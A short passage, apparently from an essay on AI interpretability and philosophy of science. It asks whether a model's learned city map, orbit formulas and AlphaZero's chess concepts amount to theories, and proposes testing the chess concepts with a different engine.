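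The map does poorly on Votsis's test, because evidence that it has one street right gives only limited support to where it puts the next. This is mostly because of how cities are laid out. No short law determines where every street in Manhattan runs, so a good description has to include many separate facts. The map is therefore a true and useful description of the domain, although it doesn't explain the street layout or apply to any other city.

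The orbit models show that a readable formula means little without the links. Vafa and colleagues' five formulas had neither link, while Lemos and colleagues' formula counts as a theory because it passed a direct test against real orbits. The ellipses in Liu and colleagues' long-context networks fall between these cases. They describe undisturbed orbits correctly, but predicting the effect of a push would require something more, such as a force law.

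**AlphaZero's concepts** have some support as a description of the network, because a weaker network could learn from examples of them. Their support as a description of the game comes mostly from AlphaZero's strength as a player, since the experiments used its own moves as the right answers. Nobody has stated the concepts as rules.

In Sullivan's terms, the concepts show how it is possible to play well and suggest what to investigate. To test a concept directly, researchers could use it to select new positions and have a different chess program play each one many times, both with the recommended move and with the best ordinary alternative. Better results with the recommended moves would be evidence about chess that doesn't depend on AlphaZero's evaluations.
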